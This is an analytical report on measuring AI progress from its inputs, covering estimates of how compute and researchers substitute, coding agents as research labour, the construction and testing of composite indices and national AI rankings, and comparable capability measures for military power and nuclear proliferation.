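Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that could do research would keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate without more chips. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

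Here θ is a scaling factor, φ describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel. If compute and labour are complements, *F* reaches a ceiling however much AI labour the company adds. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could already achieve that acceleration. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. If compute and labour are substitutes, the condition is that φ + λ exceeds 1, which they think is possible.

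They infer σ from what companies buy as prices change. A company that wants the most research effort for its money will choose its compute per researcher according to

$$\frac{K}{L} = \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2 will use four times as much. In logarithms, σ is the slope of a straight line, which a regression can estimate.

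Whitfill and Wu use data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. With raw compute as the input, they estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending.

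Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the current frontier model. It replaces *K* with the number of such experiments a company could run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor *x* accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier model's training run, *x* is 1,000. Experiments can become more expensive even as chips get cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the frontier model takes 100 times as much compute, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much.

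In the companies' data, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers could easily have replaced experiments, the companies should have shifted their spending towards researchers, but the share they spent on wages fell. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

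After Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the standard errors are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. That gives rough 95% ranges of 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The ranges lie on opposite sides of 1, so the answer depends on which model is right.

Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the raw-compute version somewhat better. However, if that version were correct, adding frontier model size to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is a reason to prefer the experiments version, though both could be wrong.

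### How much weight the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu's sample is tiny. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. DeepMind and OpenAI account for 20 of the listed years. The basic standard errors sensibly allow for correlation between each company's years, but that method is unreliable with only four companies.

Many of the inputs are also estimates. Financial statements cover wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which together make up 13 of the 25 company-years. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their headcounts, from the data company PitchBook, include all staff. They had to guess the mix of chips each company used each year. When a company released no major model in a year, they reused the previous year's training compute.

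Research compute is the least reliable variable. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio would affect σ if it changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

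The fixed ratio undermines the experiments version most, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. It also puts the same training compute figure on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the very high R² of 0.98 and makes the close fit weak evidence that the model is right.

Prices may not explain the companies' choices either. A company preparing to train a much larger model might raise wages to attract staff and buy more compute at the same time. The regression would attribute the extra compute to the higher wages, though both came from the same plan.

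Commenters on an earlier version raised two objections to the model itself. The first was that better software lets the same chips run more experiments and more AI researchers, so both inputs could grow together even if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu accepted this for the raw-compute version, as long as the same improvements help both activities. In the experiments version, the gain cancels out because better methods raise the effective size of the frontier model by the same factor as the effective compute available for research. A company might avoid this by keeping its frontier model the same size and using the freed compute to run more experiments.

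The other objection is that the model treats all labour as alike. Companies can hire more people, but they can't hire a researcher who thinks ten times faster, so hiring data can't show whether such a researcher would need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any use of headcount, since a small team of exceptional researchers might replace compute in a way that a large ordinary team could not.

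History provides some evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if compute and researchers were strong complements, the scarcer one should have severely slowed progress. This argument is weaker for the experiments version, because frontier models grew along with the compute available for research.

Interviews with AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggest that how far researchers can replace compute depends on the kind of research. It was unclear how far many small experiments could replace large ones, since some new algorithms work only at large scale. But researchers could save compute by designing experiments better and removing subtle bugs. A more skilled team could therefore replace some compute, until it had to test an idea at full size.

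### What researchers would give up

Researchers' own views are another source of evidence. *The Main Resource is the Human*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed AI researchers. It is now mainly of historical interest because it came before coding agents took over a large part of research work. Also, most AI researchers never train a frontier model, so their needs may differ from those of the leading companies.

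OpenAI's November 2026 survey comes from inside one of those companies. Taken literally, the median answers of its 101 respondents mean that losing 30% of its compute for three months would hurt a team about as much as losing its coding agents or 40% of its staff for the same period.

A rough calculation turns these answers into weights. If σ is 1, research effort is $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, and the two losses are equal when

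$$0.7^{\gamma} = 0.6^{1-\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma \approx 0.59$$

Compute would then have a weight of about 59% and people 41%. Either loss would reduce research effort by 19%, so having the agents would raise it by about 23%. That is far below the fourfold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported, though they were describing their own productivity rather than the progress of a whole team.

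The calculation is fragile. It combines medians from two hypothetical questions, assumes a value for σ and treats every member of a team as equally valuable. Respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues first, in which case the survey understates what people contribute. Three months is also short enough for a team to rely on earlier experiments. But the answers suggest that OpenAI's researchers consider both people and compute important, and a measure based on only one would miss the other.

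### When chips do the research

Coding agents run on chips and do work that researchers would otherwise do, so they turn compute into research labour. Whitfill and Wu's model represents this by adding the agents to the human staff:

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inference}}}{c}$$

*H* is human labour, $K_{\text{inference}}$ is the compute used to run AI systems, and *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms, *A*, let the same chips run more copies. The model assumes that each copy can fully replace a human researcher, which current agents can't do.

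OpenAI's use of AI agents has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents worked fewer hours than people in June 2026. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October. By then, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

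Spending rose even faster. By mid-August, the median researcher was using agents worth more than $600 a day at list prices, according to Help Net Security. By October OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower. Emberson found that such spending had recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

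These figures measure how much the agents work, but the value of that work is much less certain. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each use 5.7 agent-workdays a day. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human one, the agents add the equivalent of 570 researchers. If it is worth half, they add 2,850. A staff count would be 1,000 in both cases. If the company lost half its chips, it would also lose some of this extra labour. An analyst who counted chips and agents as separate inputs would therefore count the same chips twice.

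AI use has probably grown faster than useful output. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Even this fourfold increase could overstate the gain in research if other steps slow it down.

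Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but Help Net Security notes that OpenAI had more compute by then as well as more agents. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people still supplied most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining specialists had developed solutions jointly with agents. So people may remain a bottleneck even with plenty of agents to carry out their instructions. Phil Trammell makes the related argument that the difficulty of dividing up and coordinating work could limit progress even with millions of AI researchers.

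An agent's value also depends on the model that runs it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that each extra ECI point raises the value of a unit of compute used for AI labour by 16% to 35%. At 14 points a year, the same chips would supply 8 to 67 times as much labour a year later. The range is wide because the estimates come from older models and different tasks. To predict a developer's next model from agent labour, an outsider would first have to know how good the developer's current internal model was.

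Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They use 1, because both seem to have tripled each year.
- The ECI gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They use 6.5 points.
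- The proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher. This is unknown.

For the loop to sustain itself, the speed-up per ECI point would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up after a rise of 16 ECI points, which works out to 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

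That conclusion is sensitive to the other two numbers. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Using the Llama-based slope of 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute raises the threshold to about 26% if efficiency only triples each year.

### The missing data

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's weight in research effort equals its share of research spending. Most companies don't publish these shares, but if they did, an outsider could use them to combine people and compute without knowing σ, at least for small changes.

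The missing shares may not matter much for measuring growth over time. If staff grow 2.5 times a year and research compute grows 3.3 times, research effort grows 2.7 times when 70% of spending goes to staff, and 3.0 times when 70% goes to compute. The shares matter more for comparing developers. With σ = 1, a company with the same staff as its rival but a tenth of the compute has about 50% of the rival's research effort if compute has a weight of 30%, but only 20% if it has a weight of 70%.

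Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for several kinds of data:

- research staff, divided into researchers and engineers and by seniority;
- annual research spending, with separate figures for people, data, experiments and running agents, and a price index to adjust for changing costs;
- the training compute of models released since 2024, which analysts need to estimate recent algorithmic progress;
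- evidence of how much AI contributes to research, such as its share of technical advances.

*Measuring frontier AI capability from compute, data and researcher stocks* found no data on agents' share of research spending. OpenAI had reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but we can't work out the share from its growth without a starting figure. OpenAI's later figures for spending per researcher help a little, though they use list prices and leave out the cost of the other inputs.

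The best way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

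Doubling may be too small a change for such a survey to work. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could judge their team's progress that precisely. Asking about ten times as many researchers would give a clearer contrast, with effort rising to 1.8 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if σ is 2, but managers would have to imagine a team unlike any they had run.

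## How composite indices are built

Compute, data and researcher stocks each give only partial information about AI capability, so a natural next step is to combine them into a composite index. International bodies have built such indices for decades on subjects such as development and competitiveness. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set out the standard procedure in a 2008 handbook. Builders define the concept, choose indicators, fill gaps in the data, rescale the indicators, weight them, combine them, and test how much the result depends on those choices. The handbook describes this as closer to a craft than to applying agreed rules, and two careful teams can get different rankings from the same data.

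### From a concept to comparable numbers

The first step in building a composite index is to define what it measures, because the weights should follow from that definition. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices, and economic theory explains why a price is a suitable weight. Most composite indices have no such theory to justify their weights. An index of research inputs could weight each input by its share of companies' research spending, but most companies don't publish that breakdown.

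Builders of composite indices too often mix inputs with outputs when choosing indicators. The handbook gives the example of an innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products, although only the number of new products measures innovation performance. An index meant to predict AI capability from inputs should exclude outputs such as test scores and counts of notable models, because they already reflect part of what the index is meant to predict.

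Index builders must also decide whether to adjust for a country's size. Dividing by population makes sense when measuring how widely people use AI. But a large training run needs the same number of chips in any country, so per-person figures would overrate the capability of small, rich countries.

The right way to fill a gap depends on why the figure is missing. If it is missing by chance, an average of the known values may be good enough. If companies withhold a figure because it is unusually large, that average will be too low, and no statistical test can show that this has happened. AI data probably have this problem, since most of the closed systems in Costa's audit had no compute estimate. Filling those gaps with the median of the known values would treat some of the world's largest training runs as medium-sized.

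Next, the builder has to put chips, tokens and people on a common scale. The most common method is min-max rescaling, which gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Standardisation subtracts an indicator's mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so that every indicator varies by the same amount. Replacing values with ranks is simpler and reduces the effect of extreme values, but it discards the size of the differences between values.

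Extreme values strongly affect how chip counts are rescaled. Suppose three developers have 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million chips. Min-max rescaling gives them scores of 0, 0.09 and 1, so the middle developer looks almost as weak as the smallest. Taking logarithms first gives 0, 0.5 and 1, which is closer to how model scores rise with training compute. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, the handbook's running example, takes logarithms of telephone and electricity use because these matter most at the early stages of development.

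### Two developers, two means

Suppose developer A has rescaled scores of 1.0 for compute, 0.2 for data and 0.2 for researchers, while developer B has 0.45 on each. With equal weights, the two usual ways to combine them are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3}, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = (x_1x_2x_3)^{1/3}$$

A leads on the arithmetic mean, by 0.47 to 0.45. B leads on the geometric mean, by 0.45 to 0.34.

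An arithmetic mean lets one input replace another at a fixed rate, however scarce the other becomes. A developer that loses 0.1 on data can always make up for it with another 0.1 on compute. With a geometric mean, a developer whose data score halves has to double its compute score to compensate. Under the geometric mean, A could match B by raising its data score from 0.2 to 0.46. Matching B through compute alone would require a compute score of about 2.3, on a scale that stops at 1.

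The arithmetic and geometric means are both special cases of the CES function for research effort, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of infinity and 1 respectively. With equal weights, A ranks above B only if σ is above about 8. Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ for compute and labour are far below 8, so either would put B first. This is only a rough guide, because they estimated σ from quantities rather than rescaled scores, and for two inputs rather than three.

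If inputs are min-max scored, a developer with the lowest value on any one input scores 0 on it, and the geometric mean then makes its overall score 0 too. Index builders who use the geometric mean therefore have to set the bottom of the scale below the lowest value they expect.

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) combines health, education and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully compensate for a low score on another (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011, *Ratings and rankings*).

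A builder who wants to rule out compensation altogether can count how many indicators each developer wins. B beats A on data and researchers but loses on compute, so B wins two to one. This method ignores the size of A's lead in compute.

### Testing the choices

A robustness test repeats the calculation with other defensible choices. Suppose the compute scores of A and B came from a linear min-max scale from 10,000 to 1 million chips, so that A has 1 million chips and B has about 455,000. On a logarithmic scale, B's compute score rises from 0.45 to 0.83, while A's stays at 1. The table also shows the result of giving compute half of the total weight and leaving the other scores unchanged.

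| Compute scale | Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Equal | A leads, 0.47 to 0.45 | B leads, 0.45 to 0.34 |
| Plain | Half on compute | A leads, 0.60 to 0.45 | B leads, 0.450 to 0.447 |
| Logarithmic | Equal | B leads, 0.58 to 0.47 | B leads, 0.55 to 0.34 |
| Logarithmic | Half on compute | B leads, 0.64 to 0.60 | B leads, 0.61 to 0.45 |

B leads in six of the eight cases. A leads only when the index uses both the plain scale and the arithmetic mean. Changing the weights never changes the leader, although people tend to argue most about weights. In the handbook, uncertainty analysis measures how far the ranking moves, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choice moves it. The handbook recommends publishing each rank with a range.

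A ranking can be stable across all eight versions and still be wrong, because every version uses the same score for data. If that score is based on the number of tokens without regard to their quality, all eight versions contain the same mistake.

### Indicators that are causes and indicators that are effects

A composite index can be built from the effects of what it measures or from the causes. Benchmark scores are effects of a model's capability, and chips, data and researchers are causes of it. Similarly, a doctor can judge how ill patients are from their symptoms, or estimate their risk of illness from their age, diet and habits. The distinction determines how a builder can check the index, but the 2008 handbook mentions it only in a list of subjects for a later edition.

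If several test scores are effects of one underlying capability, *C*, each score can be written as

$$x_i = \lambda_i C + e_i$$

where λ is how closely the test follows capability and *e* is everything else that affects the score. Suppose that the scores and *C* are standardised and that the errors on different tests are unrelated. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their λ values. Four tests with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give a prediction that could fail:

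$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.72\times0.42 = 0.63\times0.48 \approx 0.30$$

If the observed correlations break this pattern, the tests share something besides a single capability. For instance, two of them might both depend on coding. A similar check on the ECI measures how well one number per model reproduces that model's separate scores. A bad fit would show that something was wrong, but a good fit doesn't prove that the common factor is capability, because developers who prepare for benchmarks could raise many scores together.

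Causes don't have to correlate with one another. A developer that spends more of a fixed budget on chips can afford fewer researchers, so the two could be negatively correlated even if each makes its models better. They could also be strongly correlated only because rich companies spend more on both. Neither pattern shows whether chips and researchers lead to capable models, so the builder has to compare the index with a separate measure, such as later benchmark scores.

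Some indicators define the thing they are used to measure. The United Nations chose to define human development by health, education and income. People can dispute that choice, but no measurement could show that it was false. Capability is different because how well a developer's models do on tests doesn't depend on the score given by an index of its inputs.

### Where the weights come from

Most composite indices give every indicator the same weight. The result still depends on how the builder divides up the subject, because a topic with more indicators counts for more. If one indicator covers compute and three overlapping ones cover researchers, researchers get three-quarters of the total weight. Builders can also ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, a method that the handbook considers best for no more than 10 to 12 indicators. This method doesn't test whether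 the experts' judgements are right.

Principal components analysis (PCA) derives weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum that varies most across developers, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. Indicators that move together therefore get high weights. Suppose data and researchers have a correlation of 0.7, compute is uncorrelated with both, and the builder has standardised all three. PCA gives data and researchers equal weights and compute a weight of zero. It would do this even if compute were the main cause of capability, because the calculation uses no data on capability.

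Latent-variable models start from the equation for test scores above and estimate *C* from all the indicators. They give more weight to indicators that follow *C* closely and have little error. If two tests have the same λ, one with half the error variance of the other gets twice the weight. This weighting is sensible when the indicators are effects of *C*. The ECI belongs to this broad family of models. The same model applied to inputs would estimate whatever makes them rise together, which might just be money.

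The remaining method is to fit the weights to an outcome. For AI developers, the equation could be

$$\text{capability} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{compute}) + \beta_2\log(\text{data}) + \beta_3\log(\text{researchers}) + \varepsilon$$

Regression estimates the weights, β₁ to β₃, from how capability varies with each input. This method is best suited to prediction, but it needs many developers with known inputs and results. Only a handful have trained models near the frontier, and few of those publish their inputs. With six developers, four numbers (the three weights and an intercept) would be estimated from six observations, so the equation could fit well by chance.

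Correlated inputs make fitted weights less precise. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated inputs, given the same sample and overall fit. Fitted weights can also go out of date. A formula fitted before the first reasoning models would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

### A weight is not the same as influence

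Readers tend to treat the weights in a composite index as measures of importance. Paruolo and colleagues show why this is often a mistake. They imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a third of the weight on each. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and none of the scores correlate, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total, while teaching and administration account for 11% each.

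Standardising the scores removes this problem, but correlations between equally weighted components can still give them unequal influence on the total. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

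To measure influence in real indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculate how much the variance of the index, *y*, would fall on average if one indicator were fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

In the 2009 HDI, indicators with very different weights turned out to have almost the same influence.

| Indicator in the 2009 HDI | Stated weight | Influence, *S* |
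|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School and university enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 84% |

The influence figures add up to more than 100% because the indicators overlap. In a 2008 ranking of universities by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. The largest gap was in the Sustainable Society Index, where two equally weighted groups of indicators had influences of about two-thirds and less than a tenth because some of the index's parts were negatively correlated.

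Changing the weights in a composite index often can't give each indicator its stated influence. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do this for five indices that used arithmetic means. In four of the five, at least one weight had to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing better on that indicator.

An indicator's influence in this sense is how well one could guess the index from that indicator alone, not whether it causes the result. The HDI indicators have an average correlation of 0.74. If enrolment had that correlation with the other three, it would account for about two-thirds of the variance in an equally weighted index of those three, even though the index left enrolment out. When indicators are this strongly correlated, almost any set of weights gives a similar ranking. For example, the IMF reports that PCA and simple averages gave equivalent results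 for its AI Preparedness Index. This shows that the choice of method made little difference, not that the index measures preparedness well.

### National AI rankings

Stanford University's national ranking is probably the best documented. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej et al., 2024) rates 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars such as research, economy, education and infrastructure. It rescales each indicator to a range of 0 to 100 with the min-max method and fills gaps with that year's median. The default weights are the medians of those proposed by four senior team members, but anyone can change them on the website. The score is a weighted arithmetic mean, so strength in one pillar can offset weakness in another at a fixed rate.

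For 2023, the United States scored 70, China 40 and Britain 27. Each indicator's zero is the lowest value among the 36 countries, so adding a weaker country could change the ratios between scores. The American score is 1.75 times the Chinese score, but this doesn't mean that American AI was 1.75 times as capable.

The tool measures "vibrancy", a broad idea that covers the activity, development and impact of AI in a country. Its indicators include mentions of AI in parliaments, the tone of social media posts, and outputs such as the number of notable machine-learning models and foundation models (large general-purpose models). The infrastructure indicators cover supercomputers, their computing capacity, exports of semiconductor parts, and internet speed, but not the AI chips that companies hold. Because data were missing for many countries, Fattorini and colleagues gave education and responsible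 AI less weight than they thought the subjects deserved.

Tortoise Media, a news company, builds its Global AI Index from 122 indicators for 83 countries. According to Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, the index adds up weighted scores for investment, innovation and implementation, and many of its indicators aren't specific to AI. Using more indicators may make the index a better guide to a country's overall technology sector, but not necessarily to its best AI models.

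The OECD.AI Index is newer and has a narrower purpose. The OECD (2026) built it from 28 AI-specific indicators to assess how far countries have put its AI policy recommendations into practice. When it announced the technical paper (OECD, 2026), the OECD wrote of measuring "national AI capabilities", which here means a country's policies, institutions and AI industry. The OECD says on the index's website that the index is not meant as a country ranking. It has a separate set of nine indicators for measuring what AI systems can do.

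India shows how much the choice of ranking matters. Business Standard reported these positions in June 2026, from a report by JP Morgan Asset Management:

| Index | Main subject | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | AI activity and impact | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Tortoise | Investment, innovation and implementation | 1st | 2nd | 10th |
| Oxford Insights | Government readiness to use AI | 1st | 7th | 14th |
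| IMF | Preparedness of the economy | 2nd | 13th | Last of the 15 listed |

India is not in the OECD.AI Index, which so far covers only OECD members. Business Standard dates the Stanford ranking to November 2024, but the Stanford paper from that month puts Britain third, so India's position probably comes from a later year of data. The IMF figures are from 2023, which may explain some of the difference.

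Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, found still wider gaps between each country's ranks across seven indices. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, compared with 31 for China and 4 for the United States. The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47 for the five best-known and 0.33 for all seven. The correlation was 0.88 between the Stanford and Tortoise indices and 0.93 between those of Oxford Insights and the IMF, but only 0.32 between those of the IMF and Stanford.

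Much of this disagreement is reasonable, because a government can be good at using AI in a country that develops none. But different aims don't explain all of it. When Levy Yeyati compared only the parts of the indices that cover innovation and research, the average correlation was still just 0.58. Differences in dates, sources and the countries included may explain some of the rest.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested these rankings against model performance. Levy Yeyati compares the indices with one another and with GDP, and the IMF's robustness check changes only how it combines the data. Neither shows whether higher-ranked countries produce better models. A test of the Stanford ranking would first have to remove its counts of models, since otherwise the ranking would partly include the outcome it was being tested against.

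Even a careful test would cover few countries, because nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. Stanford and Tortoise rank those two at the top in the right order, while Oxford Insights and the IMF rank China well below countries with weaker models. This is a reason not to use the Oxford Insights and IMF indices as guides to the frontier, which they were never meant to measure. The correct order is only weak evidence for the Stanford and Tortoise indices, because RAND's estimate of each country's share of AI compute gives the same order with a single indicator.

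## How input measures have predicted outcomes in other fields

Researchers in other fields have tested input measures against outcomes for decades. Political scientists have compared troop numbers and steel production with the outcomes of wars, and epidemiologists have compared pandemic preparedness scores with deaths from COVID-19. Some of these measures barely predicted the outcomes.

### Military power

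The standard measure of military power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from an academic project called Correlates of War. It averages a state's share of the world total for six resources: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

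Here $x_{ik}$ is state *i*'s amount of resource *k*, and the denominator is the total for all states. To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's CINC by the sum of both. If state A has a CINC of 0.12 and state B has 0.04, A's capability ratio is 0.75.

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tests how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. It compares the ratio with a model that has no predictors and gives every dispute the same odds of each outcome (a win for either side or a stalemate). That model is hard to beat because most disputes end in stalemate. Even so, the ratio did poorly for such a widely used measure, and the paper calls it "barely better than random guessing".

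They then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which estimates the probability of each outcome. In their abstract, they call it an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. The improvement may still be small in absolute terms. If the ratio reduced prediction error by 1%, a score ten times as good would reduce it by 10%.

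Because both measures use the same data, much of the ratio's failure must come from its formula. CINC gives one per cent of the world's steel the same weight as one per cent of its military spending, in both 1850 and 2000, while a fitted model can weight them differently. PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* reports that the DOE score improved predictions in many studies of pairs of states. Using the score also changed a conclusion about when wars start, since conflict now appears most likely when the stronger state benefits less than the weaker one from the existing arrangement.

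No count of resources is likely to predict the outcomes of disputes between states very well, because states tend to avoid fights they expect to lose. A weak state that fights anyway often has an advantage not included in the count, such as caring more about the result.

### Gross and net resources

Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, blames the inputs as well. He argues that measures such as GDP and military spending count a country's assets without deducting what it costs to police, protect and serve its people. They therefore exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations. He estimates net resources with a simple formula:

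$$\text{GDP}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

For a given GDP, a larger population lowers a country's score on Beckley's net measure but raises its score on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), a gross measure. Beckley reports that net measures predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross ones.

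One of his examples, which CounterPunch (2019) retells, is the war between China and Japan that began in 1937. China had more people, a large economy and a big army, but Japanese industry was more than three times as productive as China's. Japan won most of the early battles, as net resources would predict, but it never forced China to surrender, and in 1945 it was on the losing side of a larger war. Whether the formula got this case right depends on the date one chooses for the war's end and whether one counts China's allies.

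The formula is also a loose fit to the argument for it. In a passage that ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* quotes, Beckley describes a balance sheet on which he subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. But the formula multiplies and never subtracts anything. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) proposed a more literal version called surplus domestic product, which deducts a subsistence allowance for each person from GDP. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case with an allowance of $1,000:

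| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 500 million | 40 million |
| GDP | $1,000 billion | $400 billion |
| GDP per person | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| GDP × GDP per person (A = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| GDP minus the allowance | $500 billion | $360 billion |

Country B has twice the net resources of country A by Beckley's formula, but A is ahead after subtraction. Both methods rest on the same idea about net power, so we can't tell from that idea alone which country is stronger. Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, still called Beckley's article an important contribution, and the formula has had some influence. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies the formula to GDP forecasts, as one indicator with a weight of 0.83% in the institute's power index.

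### Nuclear weapons

A state's ability to build nuclear weapons is easier to define than its general military power, but many states that could build them have chosen not to. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) measures this ability with an index that gives a state one point for each of seven things: uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear specialists, experts in electronics and explosives, nitric acid production, and enough electricity.

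$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{7} x_{ik}, \qquad x_{ik} = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

"Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation" (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) found that technological capability and security concerns helped explain which states started nuclear weapons programmes, while security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped explain which states had nuclear weapons.

An additive index counts the ability to make nitric acid as much as having nuclear specialists, although far more countries can make nitric acid. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that this treats every indicator as equally informative and ignores measurement error. They estimate nuclear proficiency as a latent variable, much as the ECI estimates a model's capability from its benchmark scores. A simple model of this type uses the same formula as the ECI, with indicators in place of benchmarks. An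 indicator with twice the slope counts twice as much. If two states each have four of the seven items, the additive index scores them equally, but the latent-variable model ranks one higher if its four items have steeper slopes. Unlike the additive index, the latent-variable model also gives a margin of error for each state.

This is probably a better estimate of what a state could do. But neither measure shows whether the state has a weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, foreign intelligence agencies and international inspectors missed most of Iraq's programme. After the war, inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic machines of a type the United States had used in the 1940s.

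In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies made the opposite error when they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the programme had ended in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

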